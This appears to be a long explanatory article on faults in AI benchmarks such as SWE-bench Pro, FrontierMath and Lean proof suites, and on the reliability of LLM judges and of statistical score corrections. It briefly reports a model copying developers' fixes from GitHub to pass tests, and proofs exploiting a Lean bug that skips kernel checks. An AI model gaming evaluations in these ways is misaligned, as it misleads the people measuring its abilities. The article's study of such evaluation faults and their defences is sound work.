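Scale AI, a data company, developed SWE-bench Pro as a harder successor. Its public set has 731 tasks from 11 projects written in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The fixes often involve several files, and each task adds a human-written list of requirements to the original issue. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, leading models' scores on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

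In May 2026, Datacurve published error rates for SWE-bench Pro's tests when it launched its own benchmark, DeepSWE. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve chose 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and used a judge to decide whether the patches were correct. SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. For DeepSWE, the rates were 1.1% and 0.3%. Datacurve's website lists the SWE-bench Pro rates as 25% and 8%.

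Datacurve had a commercial interest in the comparison, and the judge may itself have made mistakes. The sample was also small, with 900 attempts per benchmark but only 30 different tasks. If 30% of all tasks were faulty, a random sample of 30 could easily contain from 4 to 14 faulty ones.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro is another reason to doubt that these rates apply to every model. If the tests reject 24% of correct patches, a model that solves every task should score 76%, but the best score by July was 80.3%. The sample may have contained more faulty tasks than usual, or the best models may be better at guessing unstated requirements. Agents can also look up the fix. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied developers' fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and that it solved only 237 of those tasks when the researchers blocked GitHub. The tests could not detect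 the copying because they check only how a patch behaves.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI published its own audit in July 2026. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had those 286 reviewed in two ways:

- AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the code and the ability to run tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
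- Five software engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the developer's fix before they saw the filter's analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, this estimate is a share of the whole benchmark, because the filter covered every task. It excludes any faults the filter missed.

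Weak tests were one of the four main faults this time, along with overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. Even 9.4% could be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and tasks with weak tests produce fewer failed attempts.

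### Repairing SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI and another company, Reflection AI, released a corrected version in October 2026. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. They sorted the 480 affected tasks by their main fault:

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 |
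| Tests too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark. This is about twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only individual change was to the files that control grading, often so that the harness would run just the relevant tests. Another 15 repairs corrected no fault.

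Some of the software faults could make any patch fail, even a correct one. The harness sometimes started up to 128 processes at once for small test files, then crashed and reported that no tests had run. In another case, a correct patch had to update a sample configuration file that the hidden tests also changed. This conflict prevented the harness from installing the tests, so the patch failed. Faults of this type caused a total of 44 failed runs across Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3.

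Adding a missing requirement could also make a large difference. One task, from the security scanner Vuls, asks for a list of the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the test required "Sample", but agents following the instructions produced "Sample.app" or an error message. None of the four agent configurations solved the task before the engineers clarified the instructions, and all five systems that tried it afterward succeeded.

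On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and the weakest of 11 systems scored 87.2%. At least one system solved each task, so none is impossible. But apart from adding one check, the team chose not to write new tests and instead discarded the tasks whose tests it recognised as too weak. Rajan later sampled 100 of the remaining tasks and found that the tests for 23 accepted a wrong patch. For another 35, Rajan could not determine whether a patch that passed was correct. The repairs therefore seem to have dealt with false negatives better than with false positives.

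The share of passes on the repaired benchmark that are wrong may be lower than 23%, because models may rarely submit the patches that weak tests would let through. On a later version of DeepSWE, Rajan found wrong patches that passed the tests on nine of 112 tasks. But among 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, Rajan confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. That is a minimum, since the review left others undecided.

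### Running the reference solutions

The cheapest way to check a test suite is to run it on the reference solution, which for SWE-bench is the developer's own fix. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, kimjune011 (2026) did this for all 113 tasks in DeepSWE's first release in under an hour and for less than a dollar.

On the first run, all 113 reference solutions failed. The auditor suspected a shared cause and found it in the audit's own setup. DeepSWE's harness uses Docker, which runs programs in isolated environments, and an add-on called Docker Compose. The auditor's machine didn't have the add-on, so every task stopped with an error before reaching the tests.

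With the add-on installed, 109 reference solutions passed and four failed. Those four failed again when the auditor ran them one at a time, which ruled out competition for the machine's resources as the cause. The tasks might be broken, the tests might fail intermittently, or some software might have changed since the benchmark's release. The auditor left it to DeepSWE's maintainers to find the cause.

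A reference solution can also stop passing after a benchmark's release. According to its *SWE-Bench Pro* page, Scale AI removed outdated tests, including some that required the year to be 2025. Such tests would reject the reference solution from January 2026, so maintainers need to keep checking that reference solutions pass.

Even when every reference solution passes, the tests may be too strict or too weak for other patches. The developer's fix for Pylint defines `get_annotation`, and the one for SymPy solves all three problems, so both pass tests that reject other correct patches. A real cache also passes Flipt's weak tests. To find these faults, an evaluator has to run the tests on other code:

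| Code to test | Expected result | What the opposite result can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | Broken environment, outdated test, or conflict between solution and tests |
| Original code, unchanged | Fail | Tests that do not check for the fix |
| Correct solution by someone who has not seen the reference | Pass | Unstated requirements |
| Patch known to be wrong | Fail | Weak tests |

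In all 642 tasks of the repaired SWE-bench Pro, the reference solution passes the tests and the unchanged code fails them. Dan and colleagues also used the third check whenever they rewrote a task's instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developer's fix, wrote a solution from the new text, and the team kept the rewrite only if that solution passed. This catches unstated requirements much better than running the reference solution does, although the engineer may happen to make the same choices as the original developer. It also takes far more work. The 23 engineers who reviewed and repaired the tasks spent 404 hours on the project.

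## FrontierMath: correcting a benchmark whose answers were wrong

A mathematics problem with one definite answer needs no test suite, but a mistake in the problem or its stored answer can make a correct solution fail. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024, had such mistakes in 42% of its problems. After an audit in which AI models looked for errors, Epoch AI corrected or removed those problems in June 2026, and scores rose sharply.

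### How the harness marks an answer

More than 60 mathematicians helped develop the problems, as Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) explain in *FrontierMath*. Every answer is something a program can compare, such as a whole number, a matrix or a symbolic expression. Under the procedure in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a model can reason and run Python code within a limit of a million tokens, then submits a short Python function that returns its answer. The harness runs the function for up to 30 seconds, and the verifier compares the result with a private reference answer. The model gets one point for a match and none otherwise, regardless of its reasoning.

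FrontierMath's answers are large or complicated enough that a guess should succeed less than 1% of the time, which keeps false positives rare. But if the reference answer is wrong, any model that solves the problem correctly loses the point, and only a model that repeats the author's mistake is likely to get it.

### Why expert review missed the errors

Mathematicians reviewed each problem before release. Second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20, a rate that Besiroglu and colleagues compared to that of ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark. The audit found an error rate eight times as high as the second reviews had.

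A problem can take a specialist hours or days to solve, so reviewers may have followed the author's solution instead of working independently. A reviewer who does this can easily accept the author's unstated assumptions. *BENCHGUARD* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly attributes faults in agent benchmarks to creators knowing their own solutions so well that they don't notice what the instructions leave out. The language models used in that study found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, which nine subject-matter experts had helped to check, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12.

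The models' results did not reveal the wrong answers either. At launch no model solved more than 2% of FrontierMath, so a problem with a wrong answer looked the same as one that was too hard. Mistakes could go unnoticed even in published problems. The first sample problem that Epoch AI made public contained a nonsensical formula, and apparently nobody had reported it, according to the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. The problem's author confirmed the error in a reply.

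### Re-marking, re-running and version numbers

By January 2026, models could solve enough problems to reveal some faults. Epoch AI found two faults in Tier 4, the 50 research-level problems it had added to the original 300 (Tiers 1–3). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records how it corrected the scores.

In one case the grader was at fault, so Epoch AI re-marked the saved answers, and five model configurations gained a point. In the other, the problem was misstated, so the models had answered a different question from the one intended and re-marking could not help. Epoch AI instead ran the corrected problem again for every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two of them solved it. A third fault was in a public sample problem. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as written but not for the one its author intended.

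Epoch AI marked these fixes with a new version number, 1.1.4. It had also changed the number for software upgrades and for a tenfold increase in the models' token budget. Readers can use the version number and the dated list of changes to check whether two scores come from the same test. Epoch AI called the much larger correction in June version 2 and kept the version 1 results on a separate page.

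### What the audit changed

On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, but it waited for people to review them before publishing new scores. Version 2 followed on 12 June:

| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 |
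|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all scores rose while the ranking of models stayed similar. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consulting firm Digital Applied, gives two systems' Tier 4 scores on both versions of the benchmark. The table also includes GPT-5.4 Pro's score, from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the top score when version 2 came out.

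| System | Version 1 | Version 1, sound problems only (estimate) | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 79% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 62% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 59% | 72.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 88% |

The estimates assume that no system passed a faulty problem and that the two public Tier 4 problems were sound. On these assumptions, 29 of the 48 private problems that counted towards the score were sound, so even a perfect model would have scored 60% on version 1.

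The correction alone can explain the whole rise for Google's system, but GPT-5.5 gained more than expected. It went from 17 problems solved to 29 or 30, although Epoch AI had corrected only 12. For the correction to explain that gain, GPT-5.5 would have had to solve practically all of the corrected problems, yet it had solved only 59% of the sound ones. Some of the gain probably comes from differences between the two runs, and chance matters with only 41 private problems left. The comparison between the two systems is also rough, because Google's ran on version 1 without the limits on computing power that applied to the others.

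The errors also affect how fast models appear to have improved. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on version 2, 50 points above GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on version 1, but by this estimate about 24 of those points come from the correction.

Tier 4 can no longer separate the best models. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists a 100% score for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on the private problems of version 2, from an Epoch AI evaluation dated 29 September 2026. The result also suggests few reference answers in Tier 4 are still wrong, since a model is unlikely to match a wrong one by chance.

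That inference is weaker for problems whose answers OpenAI has seen. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had the solutions to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in version 1. There was no sign that this access had helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Whether the audit favoured the models that did it

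A model can most easily find a wrong reference answer if it can solve the problem. An audit by one model may therefore correct errors in problems that this model can solve and miss errors in problems that only other models can solve.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, of which 20 have wrong answers. Models A and B can each solve 12 of the 20, with eight of them in common. Model A flags the 12 it can solve, and human reviewers confirm every flag. After the correction, A gains 12 points and B gains eight. All the corrections are right, but they give A a four-point advantage because the reviewers didn't find the other eight errors. If they had found all 20, both models would have gained 12 points.

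Human review of each flag keeps a model from gaining points by disagreeing with a correct reference answer. But reviewers who check only the flags will miss errors that no model flagged. To estimate how many remain, they would also have to check a random sample of the unflagged problems.

Using several models for the audit should reduce the advantage too. On ScienceAgentBench, Tu and colleagues found that five models each detected between seven and ten of the 12 confirmed defects, and together detected 11. These figures may overstate how well the method detects defects, because its own audits had discovered the 12.

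In FrontierMath, the rankings were similar before and after the correction, which suggests that any advantage was small. Such a bias could explain GPT-5.5's unexpectedly large gain, but so could differences between runs, and Google's system had no similar gain.

### Finding bad questions from response patterns

An easier way to find suspicious questions is to look at which models get them right. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) adapts three statistics from educational testing for this purpose. One, the item-total correlation, measures whether models that pass a question also tend to have high total scores.

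Here are the results of five imaginary models on two questions:

| Model | Total score | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Correlation with total | | 0.90 | −0.90 |

The strongest models pass question 1 and fail question 2. Question 2 might have a wrong reference answer, or the grader might reject the way strong models write their answers, so a person should check it.

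The method relies on an assumption that anyone who reports an average score also makes, which is that the total sums up a model's ability. Truong and colleagues show that this leads to the Rasch model, a standard formula in testing. It gives the probability that a model with ability θ passes a question of difficulty z as

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

This probability rises with ability for every question, so each question should correlate positively with the total, and no two questions should correlate negatively with each other. The other two statistics measure how a question correlates with the rest of the questions. But if a benchmark tests several skills, a good question can have a negative correlation because it requires a skill that the higher-scoring models lack, so the statistics can only suggest which questions to check.

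The researchers tested the method on GSM8K, where an earlier manual review had labelled 88 of 997 questions invalid. The statistics identified more of the 88 than two simpler methods did for the same number of questions checked, but the rate of new discoveries soon fell, and no single statistic identified them all. Experts then read the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method did best, 84% of the 50 were faulty.

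Revising GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest to second in the ranking, probably more because of the grading than the mathematics. According to a summary of the work by Stanford AI Lab, reviewers judged about 30 of the first 100 questions invalid, and 93% of those faults were in the grading, such as a grader that accepts "4" but not "$4.00".

These statistics would have been little use for FrontierMath in 2024, when every model failed nearly all the problems. If every model fails a problem, its results don't vary, so the correlation is undefined.

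### Agents that read every task

An agent can check a task before any model has attempted it. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had Claude Opus 4.7 examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Their system, Auto Benchmark Audit, gives the agent each task's instructions, reference answer and any tests. The agent must cite the files that support each finding and rate its severity. The agent reported a major fault, one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of tasks.

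The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment, where grading is often more complicated. The mathematics figure is far below FrontierMath's 42%, possibly because many of the benchmarks have fewer errors, but an agent that reads a task once could also miss mistakes that take hours of mathematics to find.

Using an earlier Claude model, Wang and colleagues checked the audit against three lists of faults from other people's work. They also reviewed a sample of findings by hand. Figures in brackets include partial matches, where a finding was close to a real fault but did not identify it exactly.

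| Check | Known faults | Share of known faults found | Share of findings confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes by Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers | 21 | 67% (81%) | 58% (71%) |
| Experts' revisions of BixBench | 24 | 63% (79%) | 50% (71%) |
| Confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench | 12 | 83% (92%) | 41% (52%) |
| Manual review of 56 major findings | – | – | 73% (91%) |

The maintainers' fixes are the most independent evidence, because the maintainers made them without seeing the audit. The confirmation rates in the first three rows are low partly because the lists are incomplete. The researchers checked 11 findings on Terminal-Bench 2 tasks that the maintainers had not fixed, and eight were right.

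If 73% of major findings are correct, roughly 19% of tasks are faulty, instead of 25.7%. That estimate could be too low, because the agent misses some faults and because a task with more than one finding is faulty if any of them is correct. It could also be too high, because the manual sample came from only 12 widely used benchmarks. Like the judges' flags on τ-bench, these findings are better for choosing which tasks to check than for deciding which to drop. The audit also flagged the Pylint and SymPy tasks that OpenAI had criticised in SWE-bench Verified.

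Epoch AI now also audits other groups' benchmarks. Stewart (2026) announced Epoch's Benchmark Reviews in *The Epoch Brief* in October, describing them as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality.

### Replacing the answer key with a proof

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses no reference answers, which avoids the problem of wrong ones. The benchmark consists of 68 conjectures, posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were still open in August 2026. Each is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and a model must prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a usable task.

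The verifier is Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. It works on the assumption that the model may try to cheat:

1. It compiles the model's submission in an isolated environment, separately from a trusted copy of the conjecture.
2. It requires the submitted theorem to be identical to the trusted one, including every definition it depends on. This stops a model from redefining "prime", for instance, to make the conjecture trivial.
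3. It checks that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, and this check rejects it.
4. It runs the whole proof again through Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step.

If Comparator accepts a submission, the formal statement has been proved, provided that the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment have no relevant bugs. A rejection is less informative because a model may have found a correct argument but failed to write it in Lean. The argument might, for example, use standard results that Lean's mathematical library does not yet contain.

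With one attempt and $300 per conjecture, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture and proved another, for a score of 3%. Four other models scored zero. After further attempts, many with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra had resolved five conjectures in total, including a 1931 conjecture it disproved that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem".

### Proofs of the wrong statement

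Comparator cannot check whether the Lean statement means what the mathematician intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) looked for such mismatches and other faults in five Lean benchmarks.

Some translation errors come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The identity a + (b − a) = b is true in ordinary arithmetic, but with a = 3 and b = 2, the left side in Lean is 3 + 0 = 3, not 2. A translator who declares the variables as natural numbers instead of integers can therefore turn a true theorem into a false one.

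Other mistakes make a theorem trivial. One problem in CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, concerned the smallest period of a sequence. An early Lean version assumed that no number smaller than N was a period, but its definition made zero a period of every sequence. The assumptions contradicted each other, and because a contradiction implies anything, a model could prove the theorem without doing any combinatorics.

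The audit's automatic checks produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the five benchmarks, which together contain 10,318 problems. This is not a count of wrong theorems, because the findings cover seven versions of one benchmark, miniF2F, and can include the same fault several times. Many are also only warnings, for example about a division where the divisor might be zero. When a language model reviewed the 427 warnings for the ProverBench benchmark, it dismissed 150. Only 398 of the findings come with a computer-checked demonstration that something is wrong, and half of those concern unproved assumptions in ProverBench's files. The checks can also miss a statement that is sound but differs from the original problem.

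These faults can move scores in either direction. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove, one model went from solving none of them to solving three, and another went from none to two. But the models' pass rates fell on a corrected version of the ProofNet benchmark, in which people had repaired statements that were too weak.

Bugs in Lean itself can also cause it to accept a false proof. At least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug, since fixed, that let a proof command report success without the usual kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Comparator does not address this bug, but Adamczewski and Bloom describe Comparator's second run through the kernel as a defence against this whole class of attack.

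People can misstate theorems even when they translate them carefully into formal language. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated and reviewed 50 theorems from a leading journal, and later AI audits found translation mistakes in 11 of them. The audits also found that seven of the original papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

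Fifty of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős come from Formal Conjectures, a public collection that had 3,604 statements and 511 merged corrections of misstatements by October 2026. An AI system translated the other 18, and Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, checked each one.

A misstatement that makes a conjecture too easy tends to be noticed when someone solves it. That happened with Erdős Problem 124 in 2025, when an AI system found a trivial proof and people realised that the Lean version was weaker than Erdős had intended. Bloom has written informal accounts of GPT-6 Astra's five solutions, which makes it unlikely that any of them proves the wrong statement. A misstatement that makes a conjecture harder is more difficult to notice. If one of the 63 unresolved conjectures contains such a mistake, every model that attempts it will be marked as failing.

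## Language models as judges and as authors of verifiers

A proof checker needs output in a formal language, and an answer checker needs one short answer. A research report or financial memo is neither, and there are many ways to write a good one, so evaluators usually have a judge grade it.

*Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI divides the marking of office tasks. Professionals write a rubric, a list of separate requirements that a good output must meet. Programs check the requirements that code can test accurately, such as counts and file formats, and a judge checks the rest, such as layout and reasoning.

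Code is more consistent than a language model judge, which is one reason to use it where possible. The judge gave three identical copies of an output scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175 out of 1. A judge also depends on the software that prepares its input. In one test, that software left the charts out of a perfect reference memo, and the judge gave the memo only 0.5. It still passed the requirements about the charts, while noting that it couldn't verify them. With the charts included, the memo scored 0.98.

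### How well judges check rubrics

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models as judges on RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 items that each pair an agent's output with one requirement. The outputs are research reports in 1,615 items (averaging 7,100 tokens) and complete records of coding agents at work in the other 843 (averaging 49,400 tokens). Two groups of people independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4%. The researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

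The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met requirements that the judge accepts and the share of unmet requirements that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything gets 50%.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
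| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges come close to the human annotators. But the researchers had removed about 6% of the original requirements as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so judges may do worse on unscreened rubrics.

Peng and colleagues found two main types of error. In the first, which produces false positives, the judge accepts partial evidence that a requirement was met as full proof. For example, one requirement was that a coding agent must not reveal its hidden instructions. The agent refused to show the user a secret key, but explained that a hidden rule forbade it. The judge passed the agent for protecting the key, although the agent had revealed the rule. In the second type, which produces false negatives, the judge adds a requirement that the rubric doesn't contain, such as particular wording.

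The same judge can be strict with one kind of material and lenient with another. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as compulsory when judging coding records, but it was lenient with research reports.

A judge's reliability also depends on how evaluators use it. Every tested model did worse, often by more than ten points, when it had to check four or five requirements at once in a coding record. Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped, but most of the gain came within three to five votes, and further votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

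### Why nine judges can be worth two

Different judges might correct each other's mistakes if they don't make the same ones. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a more pessimistic result. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority choice counted as correct. The judges were wrong 28% to 36% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been about 94% accurate. The panel's vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat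 the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

Kohli measured the loss with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, they are worth

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13, or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the figure above 1/r, or about 2.6. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

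The two findings are compatible, because overlap depends on how often judges err as well as on whether their errors are related. If overlap is the number of errors two judges share divided by the number that at least one of them makes, judges who are often wrong will overlap a good deal by chance. The approximate figures below assume that every judge errs at the average rate and that balanced accuracy in RuVerBench can be treated as ordinary accuracy.

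| Test | Average error rate | Overlap by chance | Overlap | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 32% | 19% | about 42% | 0.39 |
| RuVerBench, research reports | 7% | 4% | 16.1% | about 0.22 |
| RuVerBench, coding records | 13% | 7% | 20.6% | about 0.24 |

The three RuVerBench judges mostly made different mistakes, but they shared mistakes three or four times as often as they would by chance. By Kohli's formula, their three votes are equivalent to about two independent votes.

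The remaining difference may come from the tasks. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed, and models may share a reasonable interpretation that differs from the human majority's. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, had removed ambiguous requirements.

### Separating judge errors from dataset errors

When two judges disagree about a mathematical answer, the reference answer may be wrong. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, tried to separate judges' errors from errors in the reference answers in Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician read every problem twice. The team edited 647 problems and set aside 247 that were unsuitable for comparison with a reference answer, for example because they asked for a proof or lacked a figure.

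Omni-Judge, which came with the original benchmark, and GPT-5 mini then each marked five models' answers to the other 4,181 problems. The choice of judge changed the models' ranking, and the two judges' scores differed most on the hardest problems. For one model, Omni-Judge's score was 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini's on the easiest problems and 12.0 points lower on the hardest.

The judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these. They found 14 cases with errors in the dataset: 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers and three badly posed problems. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining disagreements, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equivalent.

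One of the 14 cases shows why the separation matters. The problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer listed four pairs but missed others, such as 9 and 2, where 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a correct general condition. GPT-5 mini rejected it because it was instructed to trust the reference answer, while Omni-Judge accepted it. Counting this rejection as an error by GPT-5 mini would attribute the incomplete reference answer to the judge.

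GPT-5's overall score was nearly the same with either judge, even though the judges disagreed about 8% of its answers. Omni-Judge's wrong acceptances must have largely cancelled its wrong rejections. The sample can't reveal mistakes that both judges made, so it can't be used to calculate GPT-5 mini's full error rate.

### Correcting a score for known error rates

An evaluator who knows a verifier's error rates can work backwards from its score. Solving the earlier formula, observed score = FPR + p(1 − FPR − FNR), for the true accuracy p gives:

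p = (observed score − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

For a score of 54.8%, a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 10%, the corrected score is (0.548 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02 − 0.10), or 60%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests.

The denominator, known as Youden's index, measures how well the verifier tells correct outputs from incorrect ones. It can be low even when overall accuracy is high. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge that accepts most answers can look accurate when the model is usually right. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate, but its index is zero, so no correction is possible.

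### How many human labels the correction needs

Evaluators rarely know the error rates exactly. They estimate them from a sample of outputs that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give this formula for the variance of the corrected accuracy:

[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² × FNR(1 − FNR)/m₁] / (1 − FPR − FNR)²

Here s is the observed score on n outputs, and people have labelled a separate set of m₀ incorrect and m₁ correct outputs. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from estimating FPR and FNR. A low Youden's index magnifies all three terms.

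The table applies the formula to a model with a true accuracy of 60% and 1,000 automatically scored outputs. It compares the verifier from the example above with a weak judge that has the error rates Gupta and Joshi report for MATH-500 (FPR 33.6%, FNR 16.2%). The last column shows the result if the evaluator ignores the verifier and averages the human labels. Each figure is the distance from the estimate to either end of the 95% interval, in percentage points.

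| Labelled outputs | Good verifier, corrected | Weak judge, corrected | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| 500 | 4.3 | 9.3 | 4.3 |

With the weak judge, the evaluator would do better to discard the judge's verdicts and use the labels directly. Even with the good verifier, scoring more outputs automatically is a poor substitute for labels. With 100 labels, scoring a million outputs instead of 1,000 would narrow the margin only from 6.6 points to 5.5.

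Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge beats human labels alone. If the judge's two error rates are equal, they must be below about 15%, even in the most favourable case, with unlimited automatic scoring and a true accuracy of 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier test. For small samples, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, which makes the confidence intervals more reliable.

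Other recent papers report the same shortage of labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports that the correction cut the difference between two conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, but that 48 labelled items per condition were too few for a precise figure. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected results were negative.

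### When the error rates come from the wrong outputs

The correction also assumes that the verifier has the same error rates on the scored outputs as on the labelled ones. Suppose an evaluator estimates an FNR of 10% on difficult problems and then scores a perfect model on easy ones, where the true FNR is 3%. The model scores 97%, and the correction raises this to (0.97 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 108%.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) used error rates from a full test set to correct results on easier subsets. Thirty of the 35 corrected values exceeded 100%, and for 28 of those 30, the whole 95% interval was above 100%. An evaluator can see that such values are wrong, but a similar mismatch in error rates could just as easily turn 60% into 68%, which would look plausible.

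Comparisons between models are especially vulnerable. In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, model A was right 70% of the time but scored 60.1%, while model B was right 65% of the time and scored 63.75%. If the evaluator measures error rates on B's outputs (an FNR of 3% and an FPR of 2%) and uses them to correct both scores, B's becomes 65.0% and A's becomes 61.2%. The order is still wrong and the gap is slightly larger, because a shared correction divides every gap by the same number, here 0.95, and so can never reverse a ranking.

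Fiedler found a far larger effect on the MMLU-Pro biology questions, where one judge had put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen instead of 4.8 points ahead. These are the results of correcting that comparison:

| Correction | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
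| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Prediction-powered inference starts from human labels for the model's own outputs and uses the judge only to adjust their average. Suppose people mark 58 of 100 outputs correct, and the judge accepts 53 of the same 100 but 54.8% of all the model's outputs. The labelled sample seems slightly harder than the full set, so the estimate becomes 58 + (54.8 − 53), or 59.8%. The version Fiedler used multiplies the adjustment by a weight that shrinks towards zero when the judge is uninformative. In the biology comparison it gave the right order, but its interval narrowly excluded the true difference.

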